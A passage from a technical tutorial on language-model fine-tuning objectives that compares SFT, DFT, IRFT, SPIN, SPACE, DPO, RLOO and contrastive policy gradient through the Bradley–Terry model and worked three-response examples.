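| REINFORCE, reward 1/π | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, −1, 2) | 4/3 |
| REINFORCE, reward 1/π, baseline 1 | (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) | (−2/3, −2/3, 4/3) | 2/3 |

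Wu and colleagues attribute unstable training and poor generalisation to the factor 1/π, which grows without limit as the demonstration becomes less likely. This argument needs care, because SFT doesn't sample the demonstration from the model. A reward of 1,000 for a response with probability 0.001 would make REINFORCE very erratic, but SFT always uses the demonstration, with a weight of 1, and the squared length of its gradient on the logits of any one token is at most 2. Writing SFT as a policy gradient is more useful for understanding its objective, which puts far more weight on responses the model is unlikely to produce than a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a match does.

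Their remedy, *dynamic fine-tuning* (DFT), multiplies the loss by the model's probability of the demonstration. For whole responses this gives π(y*|x) s(y*), which is exactly the gradient of expected reward when a match earns 1. Whole-response probabilities are so small that this barely changed the model, so Wu and colleagues apply the factor to each token instead. On five mathematics benchmarks, the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was 15.9 before training, 18.0 after SFT and 31.6 after DFT. But on factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. DFT gives the least weight to facts that the model rates as unlikely, which are the ones it has to learn.

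*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead subtracts a baseline, the model's current success probability, from the demonstration's coefficient of 1. A prompt the model already answers correctly 90% of the time therefore gets a weight of 0.1. The subtraction changes the expected update, because the score averages to zero over model samples but not over demonstrations.

*GFT* (2026) gives the same derivation as Wu and colleagues and calls SFT a special case of on-policy reinforcement learning, which learns from the current model's own output. This description is only partly right at the token level. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* points out that the prefixes still come from the demonstrations, so only the choice of the next token can be treated as the model's own.

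### When the sampled term changes the expected update

**Stale samples.** The score of the current model averages to zero only over the current model's own samples. Over samples from an older model π_old, it averages to −∇_θ D_KL(π_old‖π), and subtracting this pushes the current model away from the older one. After one exact step of size 1 in the example, the probabilities are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, and the SFT gradient has shrunk to (−0.21, −0.21, 0.42). With samples from the uniform starting policy, the average paired update is still (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3). Weighting each sample by π/π_old would correct for its age but also bring the term's average back to zero. Gutmann and colleagues note that noise-contrastive estimation with old samples remains a valid way to fit a model, although its steps no longer follow the likelihood gradient. Rejected responses in a preference data set usually come from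 another model or an earlier version, so they also change the average update.

If the loss is the log-sigmoid of the margin, each pair's update is weighted by σ(−margin), which depends on the sampled response, so the scores no longer cancel. With policy probabilities of 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44 for y1, y2 and y3, a uniform reference model and β = 1, the weight is 0.35 when the sample is y1, 0.43 when it is y2 and 0.50 when it is y3. The average update is (−0.085, −0.138, 0.223), which points in a different direction from the SFT gradient of (−0.240, −0.324, 0.563). This is because y1 has already lost more probability than y2 and is now pushed down proportionally less. When the policy equals the reference model, all margins are zero, every weight is ½ and the difference in direction disappears.

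When the reward is a separate model, its gradient need not average to zero over model samples. The average is β times the gradient of the log normalising sum. The likelihood gradient requires this term, and nothing else in the update supplies it. Gutmann and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a bell curve of unknown width, where leaving out the normalising term makes the best width infinite whatever the data.

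**Length normalisation.** Some losses divide a response's contribution by its number of tokens, |y|. The versions of PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, that Zeng and colleagues describe do this. If a paired update divides both scores in this way, the sampled term averages to

−∇_θ ( average over ỹ ~ π of 1/|ỹ| ),

which favours longer responses whatever the demonstration contains. Suppose that y1 is one token long and the other two responses have two tokens each. At the start of training, the sampled term then contributes (−1/9, 1/18, 1/18) on average. The short response loses probability simply for being short.

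### Consequences for IRFT and SPIN

The sampled term is necessary in RFT, which trains a separate reward model, but not in IRFT, which trains the language model directly. With constant weights, the first inner step of every round in the earlier IRFT listing is, on average, an SFT step. If K = 1, every step is a first step, so the algorithm is SFT with added noise and extra time spent generating samples. With a larger K, the later inner steps differ systematically from SFT only because their samples are stale, which introduces a bias that Li and colleagues accept to save generation time.

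The same reading applies to their convergence theorem, which concerns the stationary points of the demonstrations' log-likelihood. For a directly trained language model, that log-likelihood is the SFT objective. The version they ran also has a logistic weight, so it departs from SFT in a second way once the model moves away from the reference model.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of their methods over SFT to the contrast with model samples. In one test, they trained only on the preferred responses from a preference data set. On held-out pairs, SFT gave the rejected responses a higher log-probability than the preferred ones, while RFT and IRFT did the reverse. For IRFT, the expected gradient from fresh, equally weighted samples cannot explain this result, so the explanation must involve stale samples, the logistic weight or the way the optimiser handles noise.

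SPIN, the self-play method from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), uses the model that generated a round's samples as that round's reference model. All margins are therefore zero at the start of a round, and the expected gradient of the first step is λ/2 times the SFT gradient, where λ is SPIN's symbol for β.

The same is true of *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a proposed replacement for SPIN that applies noise-contrastive estimation to the model's own samples, with a new copy of the model as the noise in each round. Wang, Chen and colleagues object that SPIN's loss becomes constant when a sample matches its demonstration, so the pair provides no guidance. However, with one sample per demonstration, their own method's gradient at the start of a round is ½[ s(y) − s(ỹ) ], which also vanishes for such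 a pair and equals SPIN's gradient for λ = 1. This equality is exact only for the first step of a round, so any difference in results between the two losses must arise in later steps. A round has about 1,560 steps with 50,000 pairs, batches of 64 pairs and two passes over the data.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, even that first step matches SFT only in the initial round. In later rounds, they added the previous round's samples to the new ones, doubling the number of model samples from 50,000 to 100,000. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) notes that the official code mixes samples from the two previous policies evenly, unlike the published algorithm. Half of the samples are therefore stale when each later round begins, so the sampled term changes the expected update starting with the first step.

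## How does the update relate to the Bradley–Terry model?

The Bradley–Terry gradient is the same difference of reward gradients as in inverse reinforcement learning, multiplied by the probability, under the current rewards, of ranking the rejected response above the preferred one. Both are maximum-likelihood gradients. They differ because a demonstration is a choice among all possible responses, whereas a preference label is a choice between two.

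### The gradient and its weight

Suppose a judge prefers y to y′. The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of this choice is log σ(m), where m = r_φ(x, y) − r_φ(x, y′) is the margin. The derivative of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m), which equals σ(−m), so the chain rule gives

∇_φ log σ(m) = σ(−m) · [ ∇_φ r_φ(x, y) − ∇_φ r_φ(x, y′) ].

The factor σ(−m) is the probability, under the current rewards, that the judge would have preferred y′. It is 0.50 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. At a margin of −2, where the rewards rank the pair the wrong way round, it is 0.88. Bradley–Terry training therefore gives a pair with a margin of 0 about 75 times as much weight as a pair with a margin of 5. The IRL gradient multiplies every pair by 1/β, so the weight doesn't depend on the margin.

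The weight also lets training settle when judges disagree. If a fraction f of them prefer y and the rest prefer y′, the average gradient is

[ f − σ(m) ] · [ ∇_φ r_φ(x, y) − ∇_φ r_φ(x, y′) ].

The update is zero when the predicted probability matches the observed frequency. If 75% of judges prefer y, the margin settles at log 3, or about 1.10.

### Linear and logistic losses

A constant weight corresponds to the *linear loss* −m, where m is the margin, and the Bradley–Terry weight to the *logistic loss* −log σ(m). The logistic loss is never below zero, but the linear loss falls without limit as m grows. Even when a quarter of the judges disagree with the rest, the average linear loss is −0.5m, which still has no lower limit.

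In the three-response example, the margins under the two losses diverge quickly. If a table of rewards starts at zero and we train it repeatedly on y3 against y1 with a step size of 1, the linear loss adds 2 to the margin at every step, so the margin is 200 after 100 steps. With the logistic loss, it is about 5.3. The logistic margin also keeps growing, since y3 wins every comparison, but only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps.

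The max–min problem behind RFT is also linear in the margin, and its rewards diverge if the policy stays fixed. Practical methods take many reward steps between policy updates, so they need a loss whose gradient shrinks as the margin grows. Li and colleagues give this as a reason for using the log-sigmoid in IRFT, where it keeps the log-likelihoods from growing too much.

### A choice from all responses or from two

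Demonstrations and preference labels can both be modeled as records of a choice, made from all possible responses for a demonstration and from two for a preference label. The chooser gives each response a value, adds independent random noise to each value and picks the response with the highest total. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the probability of picking a response from any set is proportional to the exponential of its value. Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model this way.

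The full choice model is the optimal policy π_φ(y|x) from the IRL derivation, which is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp( r_φ(x, y)/β ). To get from it to pairs, we need an assumption about what happens when the set of options shrinks. The usual one is *Luce's choice axiom*. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, state it, the relative likelihood of choosing one object over another doesn't depend on which other objects are present. It is a probabilistic form of the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Under this axiom, a chooser who can pick only y or y′ keeps the same odds between them:

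P(y beats y′ | x) = π_φ(y|x) / ( π_φ(y|x) + π_φ(y′|x) ).

The normalising sum Z_φ(x) cancels, which leaves

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ( [ r_φ(x, y) − r_φ(x, y′) ]/β + log( π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(y′|x) ) ).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for the reference model. The term is zero for every pair only if π_ref is uniform, as it is in the three-response example. Recovering the standard model also requires dividing the rewards by β, a factor that Zeng and colleagues omit when they make the same reduction.

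For a real language model the term can be large. Suppose the reference probabilities of y1, y2 and y3 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and all three rewards are equal. The formula predicts that y1 beats y3 with probability 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, whereas the standard Bradley–Terry model predicts 0.5. The standard model seems more natural for a judge who reads two finished responses, since the probability of generating a response need not affect how the judge rates it. But if judges do favour familiar text, a standard reward model includes log π_ref in the reward it learns. Training a policy on that reward with a KL penalty towards the same π_ref then counts the reference model twice.

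Luce's axiom is itself open to doubt. In the best-known counterexample, a commuter is indifferent between a car and a red bus. If the operator adds an identical blue bus, the axiom implies that the odds between the car and the red bus stay even, so the car's share falls from a half to a third. In reality, the two buses would probably split the bus passengers and leave the car's share unchanged. Paraphrases cause the same problem. Suppose y1 and y2 are two wordings of one answer, and experts give this answer half the time, using each wording equally often, and y3 the other half. The demonstration frequencies are then 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. A full choice model with a uniform reference predicts that y3 beats y1 two times out of three, although the experts have no preference between the two answers.

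The weight in the Bradley–Terry gradient follows from the size of the choice set. For a choice from all responses, the likelihood gradient is the reward gradient at the chosen response minus its average over the model's own choices. The same holds for a choice from two, but here the average has only two terms and needs no sampling:

∇r(y) − [ σ(m) ∇r(y) + σ(−m) ∇r(y′) ] = σ(−m) · [ ∇r(y) − ∇r(y′) ].

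With only two possible responses to a prompt, a uniform reference and β = 1, the constant-weight update equals the Bradley–Terry gradient on average. A fresh sample matches the demonstration y with probability σ(m), and the gradients cancel. With probability σ(−m), the sample is the other response, y′, and the full gradient difference remains. A method that draws fresh samples and also applies the logistic weight scales this difference by σ(−m) twice, giving an average weight of σ(−m)².

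A demonstration can also convey far more information than a preference label, because it selects one response from many, while a label carries at most one bit. At the start of the three-response example, demonstrating y3 gives the average gradient (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3), which lowers both alternatives. A label that prefers y3 to y1 gives (−1/2, 0, 1/2), which leaves y2 unchanged. However, Zeng and colleagues note that demonstrations typically cost more to collect.

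### The undetermined constant

Adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any margin, so pairs determine rewards only up to a separate constant for each prompt. Demonstrations have the same limitation, because the constant cancels between the numerator and Z_φ(x). According to Fang and colleagues, statisticians usually fix the constant by making the rewards sum to zero or by setting one item's reward to zero. A reward of 3 for an answer to one prompt and 1 for an answer to another doesn't mean the first answer is better.

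The comparisons must also connect all the responses, either directly or through other responses. If judges compare y1 only with y3, the reward of y2 can take any value without affecting the likelihood. Preference data sets for language models have few comparisons per prompt, so a reward network has to estimate the unconstrained rewards by generalising from other prompts.

### Pairs of one demonstration and one model sample

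The Bradley–Terry model is usually an assumption about human judges. For pairs of one demonstration and one model sample it is a theorem. Let π_E be the expert's distribution, and let π be the model as it stood when it produced the sample. Shuffle the pair and call its members a and b. There are two ways in which it could have arisen:

- a is the demonstration and b the sample, with probability proportional to π_E(a|x) π(b|x);
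- b is the demonstration and a the sample, with probability proportional to π_E(b|x) π(a|x).

By Bayes' rule, the chance that a is the demonstration is the first quantity divided by the sum of both. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by π(a|x) π(b|x) gives

P(a is the demonstration | x, a, b) = [ π_E(a|x)/π(a|x) ] / [ π_E(a|x)/π(a|x) + π_E(b|x)/π(b|x) ] = σ( r*(x, a) − r*(x, b) ),

with

r*(x, y) = log( π_E(y|x)/π(y|x) ) + c(x),

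where c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt. The proof requires the demonstration and the sample to be independent given the prompt. It also requires that π can produce every response the expert can, since r* would otherwise be infinite. It involves no assumption about how experts think.

Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, analyse the general case of one real item among K noise items. Each item's chance of being the real one is proportional to its probability under the data distribution divided by its probability under the noise distribution, and K = 1 gives the Bradley–Terry form. They prove that maximising this likelihood recovers the true conditional distribution for any K, given unlimited data and a model able to represent that distribution. With K = 1, however, the method generally uses data less efficiently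 than maximum likelihood, and it approaches the same efficiency only as K grows.

Instead of comparing items, one can classify each as data or noise. Gutmann and colleagues give log p − log q as the optimal score for telling data with density p from noise with density q, which fixes the constant c(x) that comparison leaves free. Ma and Collins show that classification can fail for unnormalised models when the normalising sum varies between inputs, while comparison is unaffected because each input's constant cancels. A language model avoids this problem with either method because its probabilities already sum to one.

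To see what r* measures, let the expert in the three-response example answer y1, y2 and y3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With c(x) = 0, the reward depends on the model that supplied the samples:

| Model's probabilities | r* of y1 | r* of y2 | r* of y3 | Chance that y3 is the demonstration, in a pair with y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −1.20 | −0.51 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
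| 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.69 | 1.39 | −0.25 | 0.28 |

In the last row, the expert's favourite response has the lowest reward because the model produces it too often. The reward measures how much more often the expert gives a response than the model does, which may differ from the response's quality. If the expert always answers y3, as in the original example, the ratio for y1 and y2 is zero and their r* is minus infinity, so the margin grows without limit even under the logistic loss.

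The linear loss does not recover this ratio. If every reward must lie between 0 and R, the linear loss is lowest when responses the expert gives more often than the model get a reward of R and those it gives less often get 0. Against the uniform model, y1 and y2 would both get 0, although the expert gives y2 twice as often as y1. With a reward table and a fixed policy, the constant-weight gradient is the same whatever the rewards are, so its updates don't stop at r*. The logistic gradient reaches zero once the rewards account for the difference between the expert and the model.

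A policy trained on r* with a KL penalty of weight β towards π is proportional to π · (π_E/π)^(1/β). With β = 1, it equals the expert's distribution. With β = 0.5, it overshoots. In the example, starting from the uniform model, it gives y3 a probability of 0.91 instead of the expert's 0.7.

### Human labels and preference cycles

The same loss estimates a different quantity when people label the pairs. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, assume that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution p* over responses and chooses a over b with probability p*(a)/(p*(a) + p*(b)). They prove that the best reward is then log p* plus a constant. This result holds for any source of pairs as long as every pair can occur, whereas r* changes with the model that supplies the samples. *Score-Based Density Estimation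 from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) draws the same distinction between the ratio of one density at two points, which human labels give, and the ratio of two densities at the same point.

The distribution p* need not resemble what the annotator would write. Dumoulin and colleagues built a synthetic annotator from a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Under the choice rule above, it preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to sentences of at least 30 about 97% of the time, because long sentences have low probabilities even under a model that writes only long sentences. Dividing each log-probability by the sentence's length reversed the preference, and the annotator then chose the short sentence only about 5% of the time.

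A more serious difficulty arises when several people label the data. Zeng and colleagues describe three annotators who are each perfectly consistent:

- the first ranks y3 above y1 above y2;
- the second ranks y2 above y3 above y1;
- the third ranks y1 above y2 above y3.

Two of the three prefer y1 to y2, two prefer y2 to y3, and two prefer y3 to y1. The pooled data therefore contain a cycle in which every probability is 2/3. No rewards can produce it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a comparison are the difference between two rewards, and around a cycle these differences add up to zero:

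(r1 − r2) + (r2 − r3) + (r3 − r1) = 0.

To match the pooled labels, each reward difference would have to be log 2, and the three differences would sum to 2.08. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 1/2 for every comparison. A reward model trained on these annotators is therefore identical to one trained on indifferent annotators.

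Fang and colleagues explain the limitation by counting parameters. Preferences among n responses involve n(n − 1)/2 separate probabilities, but the Bradley–Terry model has only n − 1 free rewards. For 100 responses, that is 4,950 probabilities and 99 rewards. One remedy is to model the preference probabilities directly and look for a policy that no other policy beats, a Nash equilibrium. Zeng and colleagues cite a summarisation experiment in which a policy trained this way won 59.8% of comparisons against one trained with a reward model. But the method requires solving a min–max problem, which is harder to optimise.

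Pooling labels from different annotators can also mislead when their preferences contain no cycle. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated one annotator who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee, and trained a model on their combined labels without recording who gave which. The model learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes. Similarly, a language model trained on labels from one synthetic annotator who favoured short sentences and one who favoured long ones wrote medium-length sentences much more often than models trained on either annotator's labels alone. This did not happen with labels from a single annotator who liked both short and long sentences.

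Pooled demonstrations avoid this problem because a mixture of the experts' distributions is itself a distribution, so the density-ratio theorem still applies exactly. If each of the three annotators above instead wrote down their favourite response, the pooled π_E would be uniform. Against a uniform model, the reward would again be flat, but its prediction of 1/2 for every pair would now be correct.

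### Scorers that reason first

So far the reward has been a fixed function of the prompt and the response. Some newer scorers write out an evaluation before they give a verdict, and their score then depends on which evaluation they happen to sample. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, show how to estimate the Bradley–Terry gradient in this case. For each response y, their scorer samples a *thought* o, a passage of text that assesses the response. It then has to say whether the response is good, and the score is the probability p(yes | y, o) that it answers "Yes". The overall score averages over thoughts:

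p(y) = average over o of p(yes | y, o).

With p⁺ for the preferred response and p⁻ for the rejected one, the Bradley–Terry probability is p⁺/(p⁺ + p⁻), so the reward is log p. The log-likelihood gradient has the familiar form

[ p⁻/(p⁺ + p⁻) ] · [ ∇ log p⁺ − ∇ log p⁻ ].

The difficulty is that p is an average over far too many thoughts to list. A common way around such averages is to move the logarithm inside, which gives a lower bound on log p⁺ (Jensen's inequality). But the log-likelihood also contains −log(p⁺ + p⁻), where the minus sign turns the bound into an upper one. Feng and colleagues instead write ∇ log p as the ratio ∇p/p and estimate its numerator and denominator from the same n sampled thoughts. Writing p_i for the probability of "Yes" after thought o_i, this gives

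∇ log p(y) ≈ Σ_i w_i ∇ log π(yes, o_i | y), with w_i = p_i / (p_1 + … + p_n).

A thought that leads to a high probability of "Yes" gets a large weight. Training makes such thoughts more likely for the preferred response and less likely for the rejected one. The method estimates the factor p⁻/(p⁺ + p⁻) from the same samples. (The printed estimate has the preferred response's sum in its numerator, but the derivation requires the rejected response's.)

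This estimator is consistent, meaning it approaches the exact gradient as n grows, but it is biased because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose, for example, that the scorer has two possible thoughts, A and B, each with probability 1/2, and that "Yes" has probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. A single parameter z sets the probability of A to σ(z). The exact derivative of log p with respect to z is 0.40. With one sampled thought, the weight w_1 is always 1, so the estimate is just the thought's score, which averages zero. The scorer would then learn nothing about which thought to prefer. The average estimate is 0.20 with two thoughts and 0.33 with four, the number Feng and colleagues use. Ma and Collins describe the same kind of bias in an older method for training language models that used importance sampling to estimate the normalising sum.

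The update that Feng and colleagues ran also differs from this estimator in how it treats the thoughts. It passes the weights w_i as rewards to GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is harmless because the weights always average 1/n. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the update, because it makes four almost equally good thoughts count as much as four that differ widely in quality.

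On held-out preference pairs, a scorer built on Llama-3.1-8B chose the preferred response in 72.2% of pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, 65.2% about instruction following and 84.2% about mathematics. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model built on the same language model reached 67.4%, 63.4% and 80.4%. A third scorer, trained with GRPO to name the better of two responses, reached 65.3%, 53.4% and 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%.

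Feng and colleagues also trained a smaller scorer, based on Llama-3.2-3B, without the factor p⁻/(p⁺ + p⁻). The objective is then log p⁺ − log p⁻, the linear loss with its sign reversed, which can grow without limit as p⁻ approaches zero. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness and from 81.6% to 62.1% on mathematics. Both results are well below those of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that generates no thoughts, which scored 69.2% and 77.2%. On instruction following, accuracy fell only from 61.4% to 58.5%, a small difference for a test of 784 pairs.

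## How do the variants weight the two responses?

Methods that update the policy directly take steps of the form

w⁺ s(y⁺) − w⁻ s(y⁻),

where s(y) is the score of a response, y⁺ is the favoured response and y⁻ is the other one. The methods differ in where y⁺ comes from, where y⁻ comes from, and what multiplies each score. In the table, r(y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) is the implicit reward and m = r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) is the margin.

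| Method | Favoured response | Other response | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | preferred response in a labelled pair | rejected response in that pair | βσ(−m) for both |
| Online DPO | fresh sample that a judge prefers | fresh sample that the judge rejects | βσ(−m) for both |
| REINFORCE with two samples | fresh sample with the higher reward | fresh sample with the lower reward | half the reward difference for both |
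| Contrastive policy gradient | higher-reward response from any source | lower-reward response from any source | reward difference minus m for both |
| SPIN | demonstration | sample from the last round's model | βσ(−m) for both, with that model as reference |
| DITTO | demonstration or newer sample | current or older sample | as in DPO |
| SPACE | demonstration | sample from the last round's model | σ(−r(y⁺)) and σ(r(y⁻)) |
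| T-SPIN | demonstration; also the latest sample | latest sample; also a sample from the initial model | logistic, without a reference model |
| TPAW | demonstration | samples from the last three models | logistic, with up to six times as much weight on the demonstration |
| RPO | preferred response in a labelled pair | rejected response in that pair | βσ(−m) for both, plus a constant for the preferred one |
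| SPAC | data-set responses; also the preferred response | sample from the last round's model; also the rejected response | one logistic weight for each contrast |

### Labelled pairs

DPO takes its pairs from a fixed data set and keeps the same reference model throughout. Its loss is −log σ(m), and the step that reduces it is

β σ(−m) [ s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) ].

The constant β scales the step and controls how quickly the weight σ(−m) falls. With β = 1, the weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27 once the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one reach 2.7 times their value under the reference model. With β = 0.1, the odds must reach 22,000 times that value for the same fall, so DPO keeps pushing the odds up for much longer.

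The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the preference pairs. A tutorial by Zeng and colleagues illustrates this with three responses, y1, y2 and y3, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In the only labelled pair, y1 is preferred to y2. The loss approaches its minimum as the policy's probability of y2 approaches zero, however the remaining probability is divided between y1 and y3. A policy that answers y3 90% of the time and y1 otherwise therefore fits the label as well as one that always answers y1. A policy trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would never answer y3, because the reference model gives it zero probability. The tutorial also compares PPO and DPO models on a helpfulness and harmlessness data set, with GPT-4 as the judge. The PPO model won 42% of the comparisons, the DPO model won 30%, and the rest were ties.

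One remedy is *online DPO*, in which the current model writes both responses and a judge then labels them. The loss stays the same, but the pairs now follow the model wherever it goes. While the policy still equals the reference model, all margins are zero. If the judge prefers y to y′ with probability q(y, y′), the average step for that pair is

(β/2) · [ 2q(y, y′) − 1 ] · [ s(y) − s(y′) ].

At the start of training, the online DPO gradient, averaged over both samples, is 2β times the REINFORCE gradient when a response's reward is its chance of beating another sample from the same model. It is therefore a policy gradient on the win rate.

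Suppose the judge in the three-response example always prefers y3 and is indifferent between y1 and y2. With β = 1, the average first step is (−1/9, −1/9, 2/9), a third of the SFT gradient. The step is smaller because the model has to produce y3 before the judge can reward it, whereas a pair built from a demonstration always contains y3. If y3 had a probability of only 0.01, about 2% of the model's pairs would contain it alongside another response, and the rest would provide no information about it.

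### Two samples and a reward

When a program or a reward model scores the responses, a label discards the size of the difference. REINFORCE with a *leave-one-out baseline* (RLOO) keeps it. For each prompt the model samples G responses, and the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. In Zeng and colleagues' notation, the estimate is

(1/G) Σ_j [ r_j − (average reward of the other G − 1 responses) ] s(y_j).

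With G = 2, each response's baseline is simply the other's reward:

½ [ (r_1 − r_2) s(y_1) + (r_2 − r_1) s(y_2) ] = ½ (r_1 − r_2) [ s(y_1) − s(y_2) ].

This paired update has a weight of half the reward difference. It raises the probability of the higher-reward response and lowers that of the other, and it is zero when the rewards are equal. In the example, where y3 has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, sampling y3 and y1 gives an update of (−1/2, 0, 1/2), the same as a DPO step with β = 1 at a margin of zero.

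With two samples, GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference between their rewards. A reward gap of 0.01 and a gap of 10 produce equally large steps, so the rewards only determine which response is preferred.

RLOO needs fresh samples, because its baseline relies on the score averaging to zero. Correcting for other samples with a ratio of probabilities requires the probability with which the source produced each response, which nobody knows for text written by people. Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, remove both requirements. For a pair with rewards R(y) and R(y′), let d = R(y) − R(y′), and let m be the implicit reward of y minus that of y′. Their method follows the gradient

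(d − m) · [ s(y) − s(y′) ].

The corresponding loss is, up to a constant, (m − d)²/(2β), a regression that fits the difference in implicit rewards to the difference in actual rewards. At the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective, the two differences are equal for every pair, so each pair's update is zero whatever its source, and the loss needs no correction for the source. Flet-Berliac and colleagues prove that this policy is the unique optimum, provided that the data sources and the reference model can all produce the same set of responses. They also stress that the baseline must be the other response's regularised reward, because an arbitrary baseline would bias the result.

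The weight d − m becomes negative when the margin m exceeds d. With a reward of 1 for y3, 0 for the others and β = 1, the pair of y3 and y1 starts with a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.6 at a margin of 0.4 and to zero at a margin of 1, where y3 has a probability of 0.58. At a margin of 1.5, the weight is −0.5 and the update lowers the probability of y3. DPO would still raise it, with a weight of 0.18.

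RLOO and *identity preference optimization* (IPO) are special cases of this method. With fresh samples, half of the contrastive gradient is the RLOO estimate for a reward that includes the KL penalty. If d is the same for every labelled pair, the method becomes IPO, a relative of DPO that trains the model toward a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one.

*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses contrastive policy gradient to train on a judge model's discrete ratings, which DPO cannot use directly. The paper's other reasons for choosing the method are that it converges faster than DPO and IPO and uses fewer resources than PPO, which has to train an additional critic network.

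### A demonstration against the model's own sample

SPIN needs neither labels nor rewards. It assumes that the demonstration is better than whatever the model wrote. As described earlier, the model π_t that writes a round's samples is also that round's reference model. The loss for a demonstration y and a sample ỹ is

ℓ( β log( π(y|x)/π_t(y|x) ) − β log( π(ỹ|x)/π_t(ỹ|x) ) ),

with β in place of the λ that Chen and colleagues use. They allow any convex, decreasing function ℓ whose slope at zero is negative, and the weight on the pair is β times −ℓ′(m). The choice matters most for pairs that the model ranks wrongly:

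| Loss ℓ(m) | −ℓ′(m) at m = −2 | at m = 0 | at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear, −m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| hinge, max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| logistic, log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| exponential, e^(−m) | 7.4 | 1 | 0.14 |

Chen and colleagues use the logistic loss, so each round is a run of DPO with the demonstration as the preferred response and π_t as the reference. IRFT has the same gradient direction and differs mainly in how often it draws new samples.

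Because the reference changes each round, β limits how far the policy moves in one round instead of its total distance from the initial model. If a round minimizes its loss exactly, the new policy is proportional to π_t · (π_E/π_t)^(1/β), the same formula as for a policy trained on the density-ratio reward. With expert probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, a uniform initial model and β = 2, one round raises the probability of y3 only to 0.52, and later rounds raise it the rest of the way to 0.7. Chen and colleagues suggest increasing β as the model approaches the expert, to keep training stable.

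DITTO, the method of *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024), applies the same assumption to very small data sets, such as a few emails by one person. It ranks the demonstrations above samples from the current and earlier versions of the model, and newer samples above older ones, which turns a few demonstrations into many training pairs for DPO. In a user study, participants supplied demonstrations for their own email-writing tasks and compared the results of several methods. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT 55.5%, prompting with examples 51.6%, and prompts that the participants refined themselves 46.9%. SFT is the most informative baseline because it also trains on the demonstrations.

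*Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Feng, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) also avoids human labels. It adds a contrastive objective on whole responses that developers can apply at any stage of training, and reports higher win rates than next-token prediction on instruction following and text generation.

### When the sample matches the demonstration

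Two methods from the same research group respond to the earlier objection that SPIN's loss is constant when a sample is identical to its demonstration. Any policy then minimises the loss, and such pairs become more likely as the model improves. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, attribute SPIN's unstable scores in later rounds to this problem.

The argument holds for a single pair but not for the average over many pairs. Suppose the model's distribution equals the expert's. The demonstration and the sample are then two independent draws from one distribution, so each pair is equally likely to occur in either order. The average logistic loss over the two orders is

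½ [ −log σ(m) − log σ(−m) ],

which is smallest when m = 0. The average loss is therefore not constant, and its unique minimum is the current policy. Chen and colleagues prove the same for any loss they allow, in the sense that the current policy is a global minimum. Long responses also rarely match word for word. A shrinking signal combined with noise from a finite sample could still cause instability, but that is a weaker claim than that every policy becomes optimal.

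SPACE, the noise-contrastive method described earlier, gives each response its own weight. With one sample per demonstration and β = 1, Wang, Chen and colleagues use the loss

−log σ( r(y) ) − log σ( −r(ỹ) ),

and the step is

σ(−r(y)) s(y) − σ(r(ỹ)) s(ỹ).

SPACE's two weights are equal at the start of a round and then diverge. Suppose the implicit reward has fallen to −0.5 for the demonstration and −3 for the sample. SPIN's margin is then 2.5, so it gives both scores a weight of only 0.08, even though the demonstration has become less likely. SPACE gives the demonstration a weight of 0.62 and the sample 0.05, so its update mainly raises the demonstration's probability. If the two responses are identical, they have no effect in SPIN. In SPACE, their weights partly cancel, and the remaining gradient pulls r(y) towards 0, which keeps the response near its probability at the start of the round.

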